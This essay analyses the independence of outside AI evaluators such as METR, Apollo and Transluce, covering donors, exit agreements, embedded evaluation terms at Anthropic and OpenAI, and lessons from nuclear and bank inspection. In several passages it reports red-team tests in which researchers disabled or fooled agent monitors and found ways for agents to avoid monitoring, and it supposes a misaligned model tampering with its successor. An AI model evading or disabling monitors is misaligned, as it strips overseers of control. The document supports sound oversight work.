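Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with METR and Apollo, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

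The case looks less serious on inspection. Bak-Coleman himself says that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI would suffer most if Goodfire were biased towards Anthropic, yet it hired Goodfire after the investment was public. Readers might still wonder whether bias influenced a harsh finding about OpenAI, and OpenAI has to trust Goodfire to keep its secrets from an investor that is also a rival. Apollo's rule against accepting investment from any company it expects to evaluate would have prevented the problem. The Forum could also extend its control clause to competitors, though that would not exclude Goodfire or any other evaluator with only a small investment from a rival.

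Bak-Coleman's objection to donors concerns METR more directly. METR refuses even small donations from employees of frontier companies, but the rule on its website does not mention investors, so a wealthy investor in Anthropic apparently can give it millions. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder has been the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. According to Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, Tallinn led the round and Eric Schmidt participated.

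There is no evidence that any donor has influenced a METR finding. METR has many donors, and someone who invests in an AI company and pays for outsiders to test its models may well want strict tests. Bak-Coleman expects the objections that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former company employees have sold their shares. He replies that appearances matter as well as intentions, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". METR's own reasonable-person test also depends on whether outsiders would trust the result, so METR should at least tell readers which major donors hold stakes in the company it is assessing.

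Some evaluators are suspected of bias against AI companies as well as in their favor. Curi reports attacks on these evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. A company could dismiss a bad report by saying that its authors were alarmed about AI before they started. Naming donors and their interests lets readers judge both accusations.

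### Exit agreements

A former employee may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company she now evaluates. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign one with no end date, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would release former staff from these agreements. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

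Beth Barnes, METR's founder, signed OpenAI's agreement when she left the company. She says in an online comment that lawyers have since told her it is unlikely to be enforceable. She assumed at the time that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and as far as she can recall, fear of losing money never affected her decisions. But the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her promises and can be trusted with confidential information.

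OpenAI later told Barnes by email that it would release her from the non-disparagement clause and a "non-solicitation" clause. Non-solicitation clauses usually stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues, a serious restriction on someone trying to staff an evaluation organisation. The legal effect of the email is unclear because the original agreement allows changes only by a document signed by both sides.

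Barnes thinks other pressures do more to keep people quiet. Confidentiality agreements cover anything a person learned inside a company. Companies can also retaliate informally, such as by becoming less keen to collaborate or making life difficult for a critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Her account is more convincing because she admits to some influence on her own behaviour, though people can't always tell what has affected their judgement.

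AEF-1 could add a question about non-disparagement agreements, but it would need careful wording. OpenAI's agreement was itself secret, so a person bound by a similar one might not be free to say so. Evaluators could instead ask each team member to sign a statement that she has no duty to avoid criticising the developer. Anyone who couldn't sign would work on something else, without having to explain why.

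The comment also shows why an evaluator's rules on equity have to allow time for a sale. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and she would have sold sooner if she could. Current and former OpenAI staff could sell only occasionally, and the company would not let her give the shares to charity or to another employee, so she could not have followed a rule requiring immediate divestment.

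### Which gaps are cheap to close

Medical publishers have dealt with most of these problems by asking authors about their past interests. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before submission. The medical journal editors' standard form covers the previous 36 months. Both periods apply to disclosure, so a researcher who left a drug company two years ago can still publish a trial of its drug if she says where she used to work.

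Panels that write medical guidelines face stricter rules, since doctors act on their recommendations. The two main American cardiology associations treat a tie to a company as relevant even if the company only makes a competing product. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Narrow recusal for a former OpenAI engineer would work similarly.

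To compare how many staff different rules would exclude, suppose an evaluation organisation with 25 technical staff wants to assess Anthropic. Three left Anthropic in the past four years, including one in the past year, and five more left other frontier companies in the past four years. One other person is discussing a job at Anthropic, and 12 have a close friend there. These numbers are invented, and the table applies each rule separately.

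| Rule | Staff it removes | Staff left |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose every relevant tie from the past four years | 0 | 25 |
| Bar anyone discussing a job at Anthropic | 1 | 24 |
| Bar anyone who left Anthropic in the past year | 1 | 24 |
| Bar anyone who left Anthropic in the past four years | 3 | 22 |
| Bar anyone who left any frontier company in the past four years | 8 | 17 |
| Bar anyone with a close friend at Anthropic | 12 | 13 |

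Requiring disclosures to cover the past four years disqualifies nobody and takes each person a few minutes. The Forum could add this requirement immediately, along with questions about job discussions, close relatives and large donors. The donor question would need a threshold for shareholdings, because most wealthy people own some Alphabet or Microsoft shares through investment funds. METR can afford to lose a donor who won't answer, but a smaller evaluator with one main funder might not be able to.

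Barring people from evaluating a company while they discuss a job with it should cause few problems in theory, but losing someone halfway through an 11-week project could be disruptive. Evaluators could avoid this by asking everyone on the team to agree at the start not to discuss jobs with the company until the report is out. Waiting a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than a one-year ban on taking the job, and most people who want to work at Anthropic could still apply afterwards.

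The broadest rules would exclude most of the staff. Applying the last two rules together would remove 20 of the 25 people in the example, if nobody fell under both. The eight former company employees would also be the hardest to replace.

Evaluators from outside this small community may have commercial conflicts of interest. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consultancy whose staff probably have fewer friends among AI safety researchers. But Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it would have difficulty meeting the Forum's condition on other business.

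For friendships and past jobs, limiting the share of team members who have them seems better than a ban. The cardiology associations have long required a panel's chair and at least half of its members to have no relevant ties to industry. Under the same rule, a six-person team in the example would need a leader and two other members without a close friend or recent job at Anthropic. Even if no one had both, ten of the 25 would qualify.

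## Evaluators stationed inside AI companies

Most evaluators have worked outside AI companies, spending a few weeks on a model that was almost ready for release. In autumn 2026, several began working inside the companies as embedded evaluators. This lets them see far more, but they also spend months among the people they are judging.

The main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that they can test models earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. A company may also use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do harm in that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether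 its monitoring software covers every AI agent in use.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a small-scale trial of this earlier in the year, in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Prompting a finished model would not have revealed either result.

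### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and the company announced the first team on 15 October. It gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

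Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company and to have expertise in frontier models. It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

The Accenture deal may conflict with the rule on financial dependence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. If Anthropic uses some of its investment to pay Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, Accenture could lose substantial income by writing a harsh report.

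OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Each assessor's access depends on what OpenAI thinks the evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results), and can set its own priorities within agreed limits.

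Two of the assessors have published their terms in some detail: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Team | Six people | Six people | People OpenAI has approved |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and past transcripts |
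| Publication | Risk analysis, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| What the company can redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The limit on what Transluce can publish is the most damaging of these terms. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't see the results, even though such models are a main reason for embedding evaluators. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, which is useful if the committee acts on it, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it does.

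Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a remark that is true but embarrassing. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits its conclusions. Transluce plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

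The AI Evaluator Forum had set a higher standard in its open letter of 18 September, which more than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, and for several evaluation organisations at each company, free to report where they disagree. Under its proposals, companies could redact only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets, and evaluators could go straight to the board. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

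Transluce chairs the Forum, and three of its leaders signed the letter. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms that fall below the letter's minimum on both access and publication. It was open about this, calls the pilot a first step, and may well have been right to accept the terms available. But the agreement shows how little an evaluator can insist on when the company can choose another.

### How a long stay changes the relationship

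METR has described how such dependence has affected its own work. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, it examined internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR wrote that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this influenced the design of the project and smaller decisions.

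METR let any company withdraw before approving the use of its information, without readers learning that it had been involved. METR contested redactions only when they seemed important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an editor might have cut some of the omitted claims anyway. But all these decisions favoured the companies, and METR says the relationships mattered. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

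METR made those decisions in a project with a one-month assessment window. An evaluator who works inside a company for a year must make many more, about people she eats lunch with. If she finds a serious hole in a monitoring system, the engineer who built it may be the person who showed her round in her first week. She will probably tell him privately and let him fix it, which is good for safety. It will be harder to decide whether the public report should still mention the hole after he has fixed it.

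Friendships with employees also help an evaluator do her job. Employees tell people they trust about shortcuts and near misses that never appear in formal documents. An evaluator who kept her distance would be more independent, but she might learn little more than she could have from outside.

A long stay also works as an extended job interview. After four months, OpenAI's managers will know which of Apollo's six people are good and which are easy to work with, and the evaluators will know whether they would like to work at OpenAI. One METR evaluator was already discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment. A company can even try to hire a whole organization by buying it, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire for more than $5 billion. However, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

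The need to renew access may be the strongest pressure on these evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they have yet to finalise. Transluce could therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access, and he is right that disclosure does little, since every evaluator has the same hope. Longer contracts would help more. If a company guaranteed access for two years and could end it early only for a security breach or similar misconduct, the evaluator could publish several critical reports before having to ask for more access.

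### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

Bak-Coleman traces embedded evaluation to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, while Amodei compared it to bank supervision. Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors have dealt with the same problem for decades.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and put them at every site after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Most sites now have at least two. The NRC employs the inspectors and recovers most of its costs through fees that plant owners must pay. Federal rules require owners to give inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

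Inspectors, their spouses and their minor children can't own shares in companies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of prohibited securities, which includes plant owners. An inspector can stay at one plant for at most seven years. Managers visit to check the inspectors' objectivity, and specialists from regional offices carry out many of the inspections.

None of this guarantees that inspectors will find a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the resident inspectors had seen a record of the leakage two years earlier without grasping how serious it was. That looks more like a failure of expertise or attention than a result of friendship with plant staff. The inspector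 general also found that the NRC had let the plant run past the date the agency preferred for an inspection, largely to spare the owner expense. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so an agency can defer to a company even when the officials responsible aren't stationed at its site.

Bank supervisors work on site in much larger numbers. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners were based at JPMorgan Chase, roughly 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That year the bank lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made by its London office. Even with examiners on site, the OCC depended on the bank for information. Senate investigators found that the bank had stopped giving the OCC some routine reports on the unit responsible, and that the OCC did not ask for them until the trades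 were in the news.

The clearest evidence of inspectors growing close to their hosts comes from the New York Fed. In 2009, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He described a culture of deference to the banks and to superiors. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed, which had dismissed her in 2012, denied that her findings were the reason. A court threw out her lawsuit, and she had an obvious grievance, but Beim's report had reached a similar conclusion before she was hired.

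The usual remedy is rotation; the OCC, for example, normally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. There seems to be no good study of whether the nuclear or banking limits improve inspections, but researchers have studied related kinds of work.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, and if the audit team was less experienced or less trained. General experience therefore seems to increase what auditors report, while familiarity with a particular factory reduces it. Factories may also have improved between visits, which would explain some of the drop in violations reported by returning auditors.

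Financial auditing provides evidence on the benefits and costs of rotating evaluators. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China, where the partner who leads an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. Auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first, perhaps because the departing partner expected a successor to check the work and the new partner had no past decisions to defend. But Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more common in the first three years after a company changed its audit firm, and no more common when the firm had stayed for a long time.

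The difference is probably that a new partner inherits the firm's files and colleagues, while a new firm has to start again. For AI, this suggests moving individual evaluators from company to company while their organisation stays at each one. For instance, METR could send its Anthropic team to OpenAI after two years and replace it with staff who had not worked at Anthropic.

Confidentiality makes it harder to move evaluators between AI companies than to move inspectors between nuclear plants. Plant owners mostly don't compete over reactor designs, and they have to admit whichever inspector the NRC sends. OpenAI may not want an evaluator who has just spent two years reading Anthropic's training code, and it can refuse. A seven-year limit would also have little effect in AI evaluation, because METR dates only from 2022 and few people stay in one job that long.

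### Gyges's criticism and the case for voluntary access

Four days after Amodei made the bank comparison, Gyges responded in an essay that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges's most serious complaint is about METR's independence, including the social ties it has disclosed. Gyges also points out that the free model use METR accepts is worth money, since the companies sell it.

Gyges then traces donations to METR back towards Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. These links are too indirect to tell us much about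 METR's findings, although a bank supervisor with similar ones would face awkward questions. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses a more direct tie to Anthropic, whose employees provided 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue from their personal holdings. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which should be fairly cheap and would give METR a better answer to its critics.

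The second complaint is that METR has too few staff. It has about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Authority is the third, and the comparison with banking is weakest here. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and they can call on the government's powers to fine it or restrict its business. METR has no power to make Anthropic do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers.

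Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its October terms. Those terms gave METR firmer rights to publish than it had during the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, when Anthropic could veto the whole text. This is an improvement, but it doesn't change the problem of authority. METR does have some leverage through publicity, because if Anthropic expelled the team after a critical report, METR could say so, and Anthropic would look bad compared with any competitor that had kept its evaluators.

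Voluntary access has already produced findings nobody else could have published, which is the best reply to Gyges. Using Anthropic's private data, METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. In October 2026, METR also reported on a three-week test in which one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. No American regulator had the power to demand that information, and waiting for one would have left the monitoring gap open longer.

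Gyges is right that embedded evaluation isn't supervision, and Amodei's comparison makes it sound stronger than it is. Embedded evaluators are more like invited guests with a right to describe most of what they saw. This is worth having as long as legislators don't treat it as a substitute for oversight with legal force. The Forum's letter likewise calls embedded evaluation a complement to other kinds of oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making the embedded evaluators government officials.

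### How many evaluators continuous coverage would need

The projects so far give a rough idea of the staff required. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and covered one question. Apollo's six people will spend four months (two person-years) on whether OpenAI's models try to subvert control. Neither project covers biological risk, for example, so a single team can't cover every important risk.

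For continuous coverage, the number of evaluators needed is:

**Evaluators = companies × posts at each company ÷ share of the year spent there × allowance for handovers**

The table assumes five companies and teams of six. Each evaluator spends nine months of the year embedded and the rest on leave, training and other work. Evaluators move on every two years, after a three-month overlap with their successors, which adds an eighth to the total. Every three evaluators need one colleague outside the company for engineering, security, legal work or review.

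| | One team per company | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at each company | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Posts at five companies | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Evaluators needed to fill them | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| With handovers | 45 | 90 | 180 |
| With support staff | 60 | 120 | 240 |

One team at each company could follow a single subject, such as misalignment. Two teams would meet the Forum's request for more than one organisation at each company, and four could divide misalignment, hacking, biological risks and the company's own safety practices between them. Even one team per company needs 45 evaluators in total, nearly twice METR's 25 technical staff, and two teams per company need 90.

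The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If companies required evaluators to wait six months before joining a rival, the middle version would need 110 evaluators instead of 90, although evaluators could spend those months training recruits or building public tests. AI may take over some of the transcript reading, which would allow smaller teams. Giving each of five companies as many examiners as JPMorgan had in 2012 would take 550 people on site, before allowing for leave or handovers. That figure is probably much too high, because a bank has far more separate businesses to watch than an AI company does.

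The main obstacle is finding qualified people, rather than money. At $400,000 each, around the middle of METR's pay range for technical staff, the 120 people in the middle version would cost $48 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year on evaluation capacity. But a rapid expansion would have to recruit people who now test models at METR, Apollo and UK AISI, or who work on the companies' own safety teams. Recruits from the safety teams would have shares to sell in the company they had just left, and friends who still work there.
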